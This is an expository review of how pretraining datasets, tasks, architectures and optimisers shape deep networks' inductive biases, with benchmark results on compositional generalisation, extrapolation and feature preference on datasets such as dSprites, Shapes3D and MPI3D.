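# How pretraining datasets and tasks shape what deep networks transfer and how robust they are

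## The question and the ideas it rests on

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest phase in training a deep neural network. Developers train the network on a large collection of images or text, then use the resulting weights as the starting point for other tasks, such as reading medical scans or answering questions. They choose the pretraining data and the pretraining task, which might be predicting a label or the next word. Both choices affect what the network can do afterwards and how well its performance holds up when conditions differ from those of training.

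They matter because training data rarely settle how a network should behave on new inputs. Suppose every training image shows either a red square, with the label A, or a blue circle, with the label B. A network learns to label these images perfectly. Then someone shows it a red circle. At least four rules fit the training images without a single error, and they disagree about what comes next:

| Rule | Red circle | Blue square |
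|---|---|---|
| Go by colour: red means A | A | B |
| Go by shape: square means A | B | A |
| A if the object is red or square | A | A |
| A only if the object is both red and square | B | B |

A million more red squares and blue circles would leave all four rules standing.

### Inductive bias, and why every learner has one

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit its training data equally well. "Learner" here means the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran a version of the red-square experiment. They added colour to a collection of simple computer-drawn shapes and built a three-class training set in which colour, shape, scale and orientation all predicted the label equally well. Then they tested the networks on images that mixed the cues. A plain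 feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (an architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches) all relied mainly on colour, and their answers matched the colour cue nearly 100% of the time. The feedforward network and the transformer matched each of the other cues only a third of the time, which is chance. The convolutional network also made some use of scale, shape and orientation. Ten runs from different random starting weights gave much the same ranking. These results suggest that a network trained in the red-square experiment will most likely give a red circle the red square's label.

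The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, show that even a better learner cannot do without a bias. The table above shows why. Suppose that each of the four rules is equally likely to be the true one. Whatever a learner answers for the red circle, two of the rules agree with it and two do not, and the same goes for the blue square. Its average score on the unseen images is therefore 50%, the same as random guessing. More generally, every learner gets 50% on unseen examples when averaged over all possible two-class problems, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*.

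A learner can do better than chance only if some rules are more likely than others and its bias favours the more likely ones. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) expresses this as a formula in which expected performance is the inner product of two lists of numbers, one describing the algorithm and the other giving the probability of each problem it might meet, so performance depends on how well the two lists align. Wolpert uses the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a tool, not as a claim about reality, and warns that merely rejecting it does not show which algorithm to use.

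Goldblum and colleagues go further and argue that real problems tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Nearly all the labellings that the theorem averages over are random strings that can't be compressed, whereas the labels of real datasets compress well. Networks are also biased towards simplicity. GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones, and so did language models with random, untrained weights. Convolutional networks designed for photographs even generalised on tables of airline delays whose columns had been rearranged as pixels.

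None of this refutes the theorem, and Wolpert would call it an assumption about which problems occur, though one with evidence behind it. A general preference for simplicity still does not help with the red circle. Scimeca and colleagues attribute networks' tendency to rely on colour to this preference, since colour has the shorter description. If the labels follow shape, the preference leads the network to use the wrong feature.

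### Where biases come from

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists four components that determine a learner's inductive bias: architecture, training data, loss function (the error measure that training reduces) and optimisation. The most familiar is architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so if a shape moves left, the internal pattern it produces moves left too but is otherwise unchanged. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) describes inductive biases as "training data in disguise", because a designer can also make a network insensitive to position without changing its architecture. The designer can average the predictions over shifted copies of the input, or add shifted copies to the training set (a form of data augmentation).

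In the red-square example, augmentation that repaints every shape in a random colour would remove the colour rule. Augmentation probably has a large effect in practice too. Image classifiers often rely on surface texture where people rely on shape, and *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reviews work suggesting that data and augmentation can matter as much as architecture in causing this reliance on texture.

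The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step, is easier to overlook because researchers have mostly compared optimisers by speed and test error. According to *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), the choice of optimiser also changes what kind of solution training reaches, and designers could use it to build in a bias, much as they use architecture. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) gives an example from financial time series, where the signal is weak. Models trained with different optimisers had statistically indistinguishable test losses but had learned different functions.

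Pretraining data and the pretraining task belong on the list for a slightly different reason. When the red squares and blue circles are considered the only training data, weights left over from earlier training are part of the learner. A network already trained on millions of photographs of objects in varying colours might well start out strongly sensitive to outlines. One trained to restore colour to grey photographs might start out sensitive to something else. For pretraining without labels, Goyal and Bengio state the underlying assumption as "P(X) is informative about P(Y|X)", meaning that the distribution of the inputs carries information about how labels will depend on them.

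### Pretraining and what follows it

A pretraining task is the objective that the network optimises during pretraining. It can be predicting human-made labels, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), or filling in a masked patch of an image. Researchers call the last two self-supervised because the targets come from the data themselves. A downstream task is any task that the pretrained model is later applied or adapted to. Transfer is how much pretraining improves performance on a downstream task, compared with training from random weights.

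There are several ways to get from the pretrained model to the downstream task:

- In zero-shot use, the model handles the new task with no further training and no examples of it.
- For a linear probe, researchers freeze the pretrained weights, record the network's internal activations (its features) for each downstream example, and fit only a linear classifier to them. A good score means that the information was already there in an easily readable form.
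- Fine-tuning continues to train some or all of the pretrained weights on downstream data.

The choice between fine-tuning and a linear readout affects robustness as well as accuracy. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that fine-tuning can do better than a linear readout on data like the downstream training set but worse on data that differs from it.

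Anguita and colleagues also show, in a model simple enough to solve exactly, how pretraining turns into a bias. They study diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input feature by a product of two weights and add up the results. They pretrain such a network on one task, reset its output weights, and fine-tune it on another until the error is zero. When many solutions reach zero error, fine-tuning selects the one with the lowest total penalty. For a feature whose coefficient after pretraining was b, a small new coefficient z costs about z²/(2s), where

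s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + γ²

Here c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, λ (between −1 and 1) describes how that scale divides between the two layers, and γ is the size of the reset output weights. A larger b gives a larger s and therefore a lower penalty, so fine-tuning favours features that mattered in pretraining. For example, if shape mattered in the earlier task and colour did not, a network fine-tuned on red squares and blue circles will rely more on shape.

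This inheritance can also fail. At λ = −1, the formula's first term vanishes, every feature has the same s, and pretraining has no effect. A diagonal linear network is much simpler than the networks used in practice, but Anguita and colleagues found that the same initialisation settings affected generalisation in convolutional image networks and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

### Factors of variation, interventions and invariant mechanisms

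The program that drew the training images gives a precise way to describe how a red circle differs from them. It takes settings S₁ to Sₙ and renders an image X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ). Each setting is a factor of variation, a property that one can set independently when generating data. In dSprites, the dataset that Scimeca and colleagues used, the factors are shape (3 values), size (6), orientation (40) and position along each of two axes (32 each). One image for every combination makes 737,280 images, and the four colours that they added bring the total to 2,949,120.

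The red-square training set could come from the same program with one extra line that makes squares red and circles blue. An intervention sets one or more factors to chosen values and leaves the rest of the generating process unchanged. Here it would replace that line. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) describes interventions with structural causal models, in which a function computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. A hard intervention replaces the function with a constant, making every shape red. A soft intervention changes the function or the noise, for example by choosing the colour at random regardless of shape.

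The rendering function G stays the same throughout, which makes it an invariant mechanism. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The joint distribution of altitude and average temperature differs between the two countries because their stations are at different heights, but temperature depends on altitude in nearly the same way in both, since the physics is the same. A model that learns this dependence in one country can therefore work in the other, while a model that predicts altitude from temperature may not, because that relation changes with the mix of stations.

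The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis holds that small changes in the world tend to alter only a few causal mechanisms at a time. This can be hard to see in raw data, because moving a lamp changes one factor but may change every pixel in an image.

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not after the relevant intervention. When shape and colour both predict the training labels, colour is spurious if the labels follow shape, and vice versa. The training images alone don't determine which feature is spurious, so someone has to specify the task and the relevant interventions.

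### Strong generalisation and ordinary test accuracy

Researchers usually test a model on data they set aside at random before training. Statisticians call such data i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. In the red-square example, the test set contains only red squares and blue circles, so the colour rule and the shape rule both reach 100% accuracy.

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and its test data. Robustness is how well performance holds up under a stated shift. Suppose the labels follow shape, and an intervention repaints each test shape red or blue at random. The shape rule still scores 100%, but the colour rule drops to 50%. If the intervention instead swaps the colours, so that every square is blue and every circle is red, the colour rule scores 0%.

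Strong generalisation means correct behaviour on a stated set of interventions that the training data did not cover. Schölkopf and colleagues give a demanding version of it. For a model g and a set 𝒫 of distributions that the allowed interventions can produce, they define the risk as

R(g) = max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss(Y, g(X))]

that is, the average error under the worst intervention in the set. By this standard the colour rule fails completely, even though it does half the job under random repainting. The set 𝒫 carries a great deal of weight in the definition. A model may be robust to repainting and helpless against rotation, so calling it robust without naming the shift says very little.

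### The proposal of 2021

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* mainly argues that machine learning should model causes, and it closes with four areas for research, one of which concerns the biases of existing deep learning methods. Larger datasets, data augmentation and self-supervision had all made networks more robust, and Schölkopf and colleagues interpret each as a rough way to reduce the worst-case risk above. A larger and more varied dataset helps if it contains information about the interventions that matter. Augmentation adds artificial interventions, such as shifting an image by a few pixels, that leave the label unchanged. Self-supervision trains the network on the distribution of inputs in the hope that what it learns will be useful later.

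They wrote that the benefits are hard to disentangle and that it is often unclear which "trick" to use on a new task. They proposed fixing a set of interventions and using strong generalisation over that set to probe existing methods, training schemes and datasets. This should produce a "taxonomy of inductive biases". They singled out pretraining and said researchers should find out which datasets and tasks improve both transfer and robustness downstream "in a causal sense".

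That last phrase could mean intervening on the factors behind the data in the downstream test, where a model should keep working. It could also mean changing the pretraining dataset or task while holding everything else fixed, to see what difference that makes. A study can easily address one without the other. For instance, it might test two published models on careful interventions, but if the models also differ in size, architecture and training time, the results won't isolate the effect of the pretraining dataset or task.

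Later work has added other ways to identify a model's biases. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) introduces an "inductive bias probe", which gives a pretrained model a small amount of new data and examines how it extrapolates. In one test, the researchers pretrained a transformer on the orbits of planets, fine-tuned it to predict forces, and compared its predictions with Newton's law. A model with a bias towards Newtonian mechanics would predict the correct force vectors. Models that did better on such probes also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks with the same underlying structure, which is some reason to think that knowing a model's biases would help to predict transfer.

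An obvious objection to the whole programme is that one could instead train one huge model on all possible interventions and let it generalise. Schölkopf and colleagues concede that bigger models with bigger datasets can often beat the benchmarks for distribution shift in the short term. Their main reply is that this plan works only if the data are diverse enough, which is "an untestable assumption a priori". If the assumption fails, the worst-case error on an unseen shift can be arbitrarily high. They add that a model that has mastered every intervention in one environment may still have to work in another that is similar but not identical, and that knowledge in separate, recombinable pieces should make the move easier.

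The main reply is correct, but it concerns only worst cases and what one can know beforehand. It gives no reason to expect a large error on any particular shift, and researchers can still test the model once it exists. A collection of a billion photographs may or may not contain what a network needs to label red circles correctly. Researchers cannot tell from the collection's size, but they can check how the finished model labels a small set of generated red circles and blue squares.

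## Testing models on held-out factor values and combinations

The test with the red circle and the blue square has only two images. To learn much about a network's biases, researchers need more factors, more values of each factor, and a rule for choosing the training images. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) built such a benchmark in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, and later studies have extended and revised it.

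### Four ways to split the images

The benchmark uses the rendering set-up from the previous section, written here as x = g(y), where g renders the image x from a list y of factor values. Schott and colleagues assume that g is smooth and injective (different factor values always produce different images). A network f must predict y from x, so the ideal network is the inverse of g.

The same g generates the training and test images. Only the distribution of y differs, and the two distributions do not overlap. A network that had learned to invert g everywhere would therefore do equally well on both sets of images.

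A grid can show how the splits work. Its rows are ten sizes and its columns are ten horizontal positions, both numbered 0 to 9. Each of the 100 cells is one combination of size and position.

- A random split picks the training cells by chance. Nearly every size and position turns up in training, and the test cells lie scattered among the training cells. This split serves as a control.
- A composition split shows the network every value but withholds many of the combinations. In Schott and colleagues' version, at least one factor in every training image takes a low value. If only 0 counts as low, the network sees the top row and the left column, which make 19 cells, and the other 81 form the test. It has seen size 7 at position 0 and size 0 at position 7, but never size 7 at position 7.
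- An interpolation split removes values from the middle of the range. If 2 and 7 are missing from both factors, 64 cells remain for training. Each of the 36 test cells has at least one value that the network has never seen, although it has seen larger and smaller ones.
- An extrapolation split removes the end of the range, for example 8 and 9. Again there are 64 training cells and 36 test cells, but now the unseen values lie beyond everything in the training set.

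When a dataset has many factors, holding out a few values of each can remove most of the combinations. Shapes3D, a dataset of simple objects in a coloured room, has ten values each for floor, wall and object colour, eight sizes, four shapes and fifteen camera angles, or 480,000 combinations. Its extrapolation split holds out the top two values of each colour and of size, and the top three angles. This leaves 8 × 8 × 8 × 6 × 4 × 12 = 147,456 images for training, or 30.7%. Schott and colleagues kept the training share near 30% in every split, so the amount of data cannot explain the differences between splits. They did not split along shape, because shapes have no natural order along which to interpolate or extrapolate.

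### Scoring the predictions

For each factor i, Schott and colleagues compute

R²ᵢ = 1 − MSEᵢ / σ²ᵢ

where MSEᵢ is the mean squared error on the test images and σ²ᵢ is the factor's variance over the whole dataset. A perfect network scores 1. A score of 0 means that the squared error is as large as the variance, and the score can fall below zero.

In the grid above, the ten sizes have a variance of 8.25. Suppose a network trained on sizes 0 to 7 is tested on equal numbers of images with sizes 8 and 9, and always predicts 7. Its squared errors are 1 and 4, which average 2.5, so its R² is 1 − 2.5/8.25, or about 0.70. If it always predicts 3.5, the mean of the training sizes, its R² is about −2.06.

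R² alone does not show whether a network extrapolates. A network that never predicts a size above the training range can still score 0.70 on unseen sizes, and it could score 0.83 over all 36 test cells, 16 of which have sizes seen in training.

Schott and colleagues therefore also compute a ratio of distances,

r = |f(x) − ȳ| / |y − ȳ|

where ȳ is the factor's mean. A network that answers 7 for an object of size 9 gets r = |7 − 3.5| / |9 − 3.5|, or about 0.64. A correct answer gives 1, and an answer equal to the mean gives 0. The ratio ignores direction, so an answer of 0 would also score 0.64, and one has to read it alongside the predictions themselves.

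### What the first benchmark found

Schott and colleagues used dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D and CelebGlow. MPI3D contains photographs of objects mounted on a robotic finger. They made CelebGlow with a face-generating network, varying smile, age and blondness in six steps each.

They tested 17 approaches and trained more than 2,000 models. Ten approaches trained a network directly on labelled factor values. Four first learned a compressed representation without those labels, in most cases from pairs of related images, and then trained a small network to read the factors from it. The other three started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned all the weights.

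Scores fell most on MPI3D. The table gives test R² in percent for the three architectures that Schott and colleagues trained from both random and ImageNet weights.

| Network | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random weights | 100.0 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 99.8 | 23.8 | 43.6 | 54.1 |
| ResNet-101, random weights | 100.0 | 26.1 | 23.3 | 20.7 |
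| ResNet-101, pretrained | 99.8 | 37.0 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| DenseNet, random weights | 100.0 | 44.0 | 54.6 | 7.0 |
| DenseNet, pretrained | 44.0 | 49.0 | 72.2 | 38.9 |

Networks with perfect scores on the random split scored between 7 and 55 on the other splits. (The pretrained DenseNet's 44.0 on the random split has a standard deviation of 79 across runs, so at least one run probably failed to train.) On Shapes3D, which was easier, most approaches scored above 95 on composition and interpolation, but none scored above 68 on extrapolation.

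Pretraining raised the extrapolation score on MPI3D for all three architectures. It helped much less with composition, and on Shapes3D both pretrained ResNets extrapolated worse than the same architectures trained from random weights. Pretraining was not the only difference between the networks, because Schott and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained ones for 50,000 steps but trained the others for 500,000, mostly at a higher learning rate.

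To locate the errors, they built test sets in which only one factor was out of range. The networks got that factor wrong but still predicted the others nearly as well as on the random split, though with more variation between runs. For example, a network shown an object at an unfamiliar height could usually still predict its colour. In this limited sense the networks were modular, which goes against a common criticism of deep learning.

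The models also made similar errors. On dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, the predictions of any two models for the out-of-range factor had a correlation of at least 0.57, while their correlation with the true values was −0.48 or lower. The ratio r was below 1 in nearly all cases, so networks of every architecture generally predicted values that were closer to the training mean than the true values were, and within the range seen in training. This shared tendency is an inductive bias in the sense of the previous section, because the training images are consistent with many other ways of extrapolating.

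Schott and colleagues tested whether the errors came from the small network that reads factors from a learned representation. They gave it an oracle embedding, which contained the true factor values with some signs flipped, so that it only had to copy the values or flip them back. It scored above 0.99 on every split, including extrapolation. The difficulty therefore lay in getting from pixels to factors. Representations that separated the factors more cleanly tended to support better predictions (the correlation was 0.63), but methods designed to produce them still did worse on the shifted splits than ordinary supervised training. Data augmentation and a search over training settings did not help a convolutional network extrapolate either.

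### More images or more combinations

All of these networks saw about 30% of the possible images, so their results don't show whether more data would have let them compose familiar values correctly. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) distinguishes adding more images of the same combinations from adding more combinations.

Uselis and colleagues used two labelled factors, such as colour and shape, with n values each. Every value appeared in exactly k training combinations, so training covered nk of the n² pairs. Colour i appeared with k consecutive shapes, starting with shape i and wrapping round at the end of the list. Other factors, such as position or background, varied freely within each pair. They trained a ResNet-50 to predict both labels and tested it on the pairs left out of training.

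When each factor had three values and each value was seen in two combinations, accuracy was near 100% on seen combinations and much lower on unseen ones. On coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at recognising the digit fell by around 78%. In every dataset, though, accuracy fell fairly little for at least one factor. For orientation in one set of abstract shapes, it fell by only 3%.

More images of the same pairs did not help much. Uselis and colleagues enlarged the training sets fourfold, in some cases up to 120,000 images, and accuracy on unseen pairs stayed 60% to 80% below accuracy on seen ones. But each value appeared in only one combination, so extra images could not separate the two factors, just as they cannot separate colour from shape in the red-square training set. A repeat on MPI3D is more informative because each value appeared in two combinations, and more images made no difference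 there either.

Training on more combinations greatly improved accuracy. On the coloured digits, a ResNet-50 classified 66.0% of unseen cases correctly when it had seen each value in four of ten combinations, and 95.1% when it had seen each in eight, with 60,000 training images both times. Adding values also helped when the number of combinations per value stayed fixed, even though the network then saw a smaller share of all possible combinations.

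These accuracies are somewhat inflated because, for each run, Uselis and colleagues kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that did best on the held-out combinations. They did this to give the networks every advantage, which strengthens the evidence where networks failed. But a developer without access to the held-out images should expect less than 95.1%.

The learned features changed as coverage grew. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases:

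- With up to about 10% of combinations, the features were poor. A linear classifier trained on them could not reliably identify the factor values, even when it saw examples of every combination. Accuracy on unseen pairs was at chance.
- Between roughly 25% and 75%, such a classifier reached 100%, so the information was in the features. The network's own accuracy on unseen pairs was still only 60% to 80%.
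- Above 75%, the features became close to additive, and accuracy on unseen pairs exceeded 90% on most datasets.

In the middle phase, a network can represent orange squares differently from everything else and still misclassify them. This happens because its features are not additive, so orange squares are not represented where one would expect from other orange objects and other squares.

### When two combinations per value are enough

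Additive features have a precise definition, which Uselis and colleagues call linear factorisation. The feature vector for colour i and shape j is a sum,

u(i, j) = aᵢ + bⱼ

with one vector for each colour and one for each shape. If features have this form, a network can get by with very few combinations. Uselis and colleagues prove that two per value are enough for a linear classifier to identify every unseen pair, provided that the colour and shape vectors are sufficiently independent of each other.

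With ten colours and ten shapes, the cyclic design shows 20 pairs and leaves 80 unseen. Colour 0 appears with shapes 0 and 1, colour 1 with shapes 1 and 2, and so on until colour 9, which appears with shapes 9 and 0. Nobody has shown the network colour 0 with shape 2, but its feature vector follows from three pairs that it has seen:

u(0, 2) = u(0, 1) − u(1, 1) + u(1, 2)

The right-hand side expands to a₀ + b₁ − a₁ − b₁ + a₁ + b₂, which simplifies to a₀ + b₂. Pairs further from the cycle need longer chains. The shortest chain for colour 0 with shape 5 uses nine seen pairs. Real features are only approximately additive, and the errors can build up along such a chain.

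The proof treats the 20 equations as independent, but only 19 are, because adding the same vector to all ten colour vectors and subtracting it from all ten shape vectors leaves every sum unchanged. This doesn't affect the result, since the sums identify the pairs, and centring the vectors on zero removes the ambiguity.

The result depends on which 20 pairs are seen. Suppose colours 0 to 4 appear only with shapes 0 to 4, and colours 5 to 9 only with shapes 5 to 9, with each group forming its own smaller cycle. Every value still appears in two combinations. The seen pairs still determine the 30 unseen pairs within the groups, but not the 50 pairs that cross between them, because adding any nonzero vector to the first five colours and subtracting it from the first five shapes changes the crossing pairs while leaving all 20 observed sums the same.

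The result therefore depends on whether the seen pairs link all the values. Without such links, seeing each value in two combinations is not enough. When the links exist, some values can appear only once. For example, the composition split described earlier uses one row and one column of the grid, a total of 19 pairs. Most values appear just once, but each missing pair follows from u(i, j) = u(i, 0) + u(0, j) − u(0, 0). If the features of Schott and colleagues' networks had been additive in this way, a suitable linear readout could have passed their composition test.

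### How far pretrained features are additive

Uselis and colleagues then asked whether large pretrained models already have additive features. They tested CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and several versions of DINO, which learns from images without labels. They estimated a vector for each factor value from two combinations per value, then used these vectors to classify the unseen combinations. On every dataset, the best model identified at least one factor with over 90% accuracy. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2, a later version of DINO, did best on shape, scale and orientation. No model came close to the perfect score that full additivity would give.

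They also trained small classifiers on frozen features. On abstract shapes in 14 colours, a classifier on DINOv2 features identified 70% of unseen cases after training on a quarter of the combinations, and 95% after training on 93% of them. With CLIP features, accuracy rose from 64% to 84%. The pretraining task may matter here, since a ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO reached 92% at the highest coverage, while one pretrained on ImageNet labels reached 82%.

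All the pretrained models beat a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but they still needed many combinations to do well. "Unseen" is also a weaker claim for a pretrained model than for a network trained from random weights, because it means only that a combination was absent from the small classifier's training data. CLIP's captioned training images may have included many of the same combinations, although Uselis and colleagues found that even very large web collections contain few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as a melted apple.

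### How unfamiliar a combination is

With three or more factors, some new combinations are further from the training data than others. Suppose the test image shows a small blue cube. If the training set has a small blue ball, the network has already seen two of the three values together. If the training set has no small blue objects, small cubes or blue cubes, no training image shares more than one value with the test image.

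Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, placed such tests on a scale. Their index c is the smallest number of task-relevant factors that a test image may share with its nearest training image. The scale runs from extrapolation at c = 0 to an ordinary test on familiar combinations when c equals the total number of factors. They trained over 5,000 models on six datasets and kept the amount of training data fixed as c changed.

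No model extrapolated properly at c = 0, almost every model was perfect at the highest c, and accuracy mostly rose with c in between. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models scored close to 100% as long as test images shared at least two values with a training image, but they struggled when test images could share only one. A network that struggles in this way may have learned "small cube" as a unit without learning "small" and "cube" separately.

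On this scale, the composition split of Schott and colleagues is mild because every test image has a training image that differs in only one factor. Camposampiero and colleagues nevertheless measured much better results on MPI3D. They could not identify the cause because they had also changed the image processing, some of the architectures, and the task, which went from estimating numbers to choosing categories. The low MPI3D scores of 2021 should not count as a fixed limit on what vision networks can do.

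Camposampiero and colleagues also found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned generally composed worse than networks trained from scratch. This seems to contradict Uselis and colleagues, but they froze the features rather than fine-tuning them, and their strongest models had learned from data and tasks other than ImageNet classification. So far, the tests suggest that the effect of pretraining on composition depends on the data, the task and how researchers adapt the model.

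Architecture mattered more consistently. A ResNet-18 identified every factor correctly in 41.6% of new MPI3D combinations. Giving each factor its own network raised this to 70.8% but required several times as many parameters. A smaller design, with a separate first layer for each factor and shared layers after it, reached 54.0% and increased the parameter count by at most 16%. In both designs, training on colour labels cannot change the part of the network reserved for shape.

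### Sequences of operations

Networks can also fail to combine operations. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) generates puzzles in which a network has to transform objects on a grid. Each puzzle applies a sequence of one or more of 28 basic transformations, such as moving, rotating and mirroring. The network receives an input grid and a code for the sequence, and has to produce the exact output grid.

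In one experiment, networks were trained on single transformations and some sequences of two, then tested on new sequences of two made from the same transformations. The best of four architectures solved 81.0% of puzzles with familiar sequences and 0.1% with new ones. The other three solved none of the new ones. Networks trained on sequences of two did slightly better on sequences of three, but none solved more than 8.3%. Often a network applied a transformation from its training set instead of the one the code specified.

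Changing one aspect of the surroundings reduced performance less than changing several at once. Networks trained on grids with one or two objects still solved between 79% and 90% of puzzles with three or four. When the grid, the number of objects and their complexity all changed together, the best score was 10.1%.

The networks were small, with about a million parameters, and learned only from COGITAO puzzles, so the experiment provides little evidence about what pretraining can add. However, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues report similar kinds of failure in frontier language models that received the puzzles with worked examples in the prompt.

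### Generating images instead of reading them

The networks described so far mostly predict factors from images. A diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise, can instead learn g, the map from factors to images. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models from scratch to draw simple shapes of a requested size, position, rotation or number.

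For size, they trained models on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. The models were right for all training radii and 96.8% of the values in between, but only 51.5% of the values outside the range. They drew circles correctly up to a radius of about 24 pixels and failed from 27. This still differs from the pull towards the mean that Schott and colleagues observed. At every outside radius except 1, the models did better than a rule that draws the nearest training size. Larger training sets, from 10,000 to 80,000 images, did not improve extrapolation on any of the skills.

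In the rotation test, Sethi and colleagues trained ten models on arrows at every angle from 45° to 315°, changing only the random seed, and then had them draw the missing angles. All ten fitted the training angles perfectly. On the missing angles, the average error was under 2° for four models and between 8° and 15° for three, while the other three were off by more than 30° near 0°. Since only the seed differed, chance determined which solution each model found, and a researcher who trained just one could have reported either success or failure.

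Size extrapolation also depended on how the model received the requested radius. When Sethi and colleagues fed the radius in through a simple linear layer, size extrapolation was 51.5%, compared with 7.1% and 9.9% for two standard encodings built from waves of different frequencies. A linear layer places larger numbers further along the same direction, which is a useful bias when the model has to continue a trend.

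For combinations of skills, Sethi and colleagues reached the same conclusion as Uselis and colleagues, that the number of distinct combinations in training matters more than the number of images. When one requested value was out of range, the others mostly stayed accurate, as they had in Schott and colleagues' tests, but an unfamiliar position could also make size, rotation and shape inaccurate.

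### What a pass or a failure shows

A low score on a shifted split shows a failure to generalise only if the network can do the task on a random split. In the original dSprites, a square turned by 90° looks the same as before, so no network can report its rotation reliably. Because of this, the best scores on the random split were only about 70 to 95. After Schott and colleagues removed the ambiguous angles, most networks came close to 100 on the random split but still scored lower on the others.

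Failures of composition and extrapolation also support different conclusions about a network. If features are additive, the seen pairs can determine the unseen ones, so a failure on a well-linked grid shows that the network lacks this structure or does not use it. Extrapolation requires an assumption about how the trend continues, because small and medium hearts do not by themselves determine what a large heart looks like. A network that fails to extrapolate lacks the assumption that the test's designer had in mind, and in Sethi and colleagues' experiments, changing the encoding or random seed was enough to add or remove it.

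Passing such a test might suggest that the network has learned the causes behind the images. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a result of this kind in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). Their agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Someone intervenes on the world and tells the agent how, and the agent gives its policy. If the agent's policies are optimal under a sufficiently large set of interventions, they are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the reward. Nearly optimal policies are enough to reconstruct an approximate model.

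The proof works by mixing two interventions in different proportions and finding the point where the agent changes its decision. At that point the two decisions have equal expected reward, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. Enough of these equations together determine the model.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent's decision must not affect the variables the reward depends on, which is true of labelling an image but not of driving a car. The best decision must change under at least some shifts, and the interventions must cover the relevant variables, including the process that produces what the agent sees.

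Tests on held-out factor values do not meet these conditions. The rendering function g stays fixed and each image determines its factors, so inverting g is optimal under every distribution of factors. A perfect network never has to change its policy, and we cannot learn from its answers how the factors depend on one another. Passing such a test shows that the network has inverted g over the tested range, which is useful to know but far less than showing that it has a causal model of the world.

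A network can pass such a test without inverting g as the designer intended. In Shapes3D, the floor, the wall and the object are in nearly the same place in every image. Schott and colleagues suggest that networks can therefore read each colour from a fixed patch of pixels, which would explain the near-perfect composition scores. This does not work in MPI3D, where the network first has to find the object. The Shapes3D result may therefore have been determined by the scene layout, which the test did not vary.

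These tests cover only the factors that someone wrote into the program or controlled in the studio. dSprites has no lighting, texture or background clutter, so a model that passes its tests on size and position may still fail when those vary. In CelebGlow, the "age" factor is a direction inside a generative network, and a step in that direction may also change other features of the face.

It is unclear how far results on rendered images carry over to photographs. In Sethi and colleagues' experiments, models extrapolated worst on position with plain images but on count with textured ones. Schott and colleagues compared the MPI3D photographs with computer-rendered versions of the same scenes and found that most scores changed little. They attributed MPI3D's difficulty to the complexity of its scenes, where, for example, objects partly hide one another.

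The pretrained ResNets fit this pattern less well. ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights scored 54.1 on extrapolation with the photographs but only 11.2 with the rendered images, although the second figure varied widely between runs. ResNet-101 scored 41.6 and 5.6. ImageNet consists of photographs, so features learned from it may suit photographs better. With so few runs per network this is only a guess, but if it is right, a test that used only rendered images would have missed most of the benefit of pretraining for these two networks.

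## Finding which of two features a model prefers

A low score on held-out combinations shows that a network has not learned what the test's designer intended, but it often doesn't show what the network learned instead. Researchers can narrow this down by testing the network on inputs where two features indicate different answers, as Scimeca and colleagues did with colour and shape. Here, a model "prefers" the feature that its answers follow on such inputs.

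### The procedure and its score

1. Choose two features and build a training set in which both predict the label.
2. Check that the model can learn each feature alone, using separate training sets in which only that feature predicts the label.
3. Train or fine-tune the model on the ambiguous set.
4. Test it on examples where the two features point to different labels.
5. Count how often the answers follow each feature.

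Without the second step, the result is hard to interpret. A model that cannot detect shape at all will follow colour whatever its bias.

For the last step, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, use the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the labels that one of the features implies:

M = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

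Suppose a network is trained on red squares labelled A and blue circles labelled B, and then tested on 50 blue squares and 50 red circles. A network that used only shape would label the squares A and the circles B. This network labels 45 squares A (TP) and 5 squares B (FN), and 35 circles B (TN) and 15 circles A (FP). Then M = (45 × 35 − 15 × 5) / √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40), or about 0.61, which is a fairly strong preference for shape.

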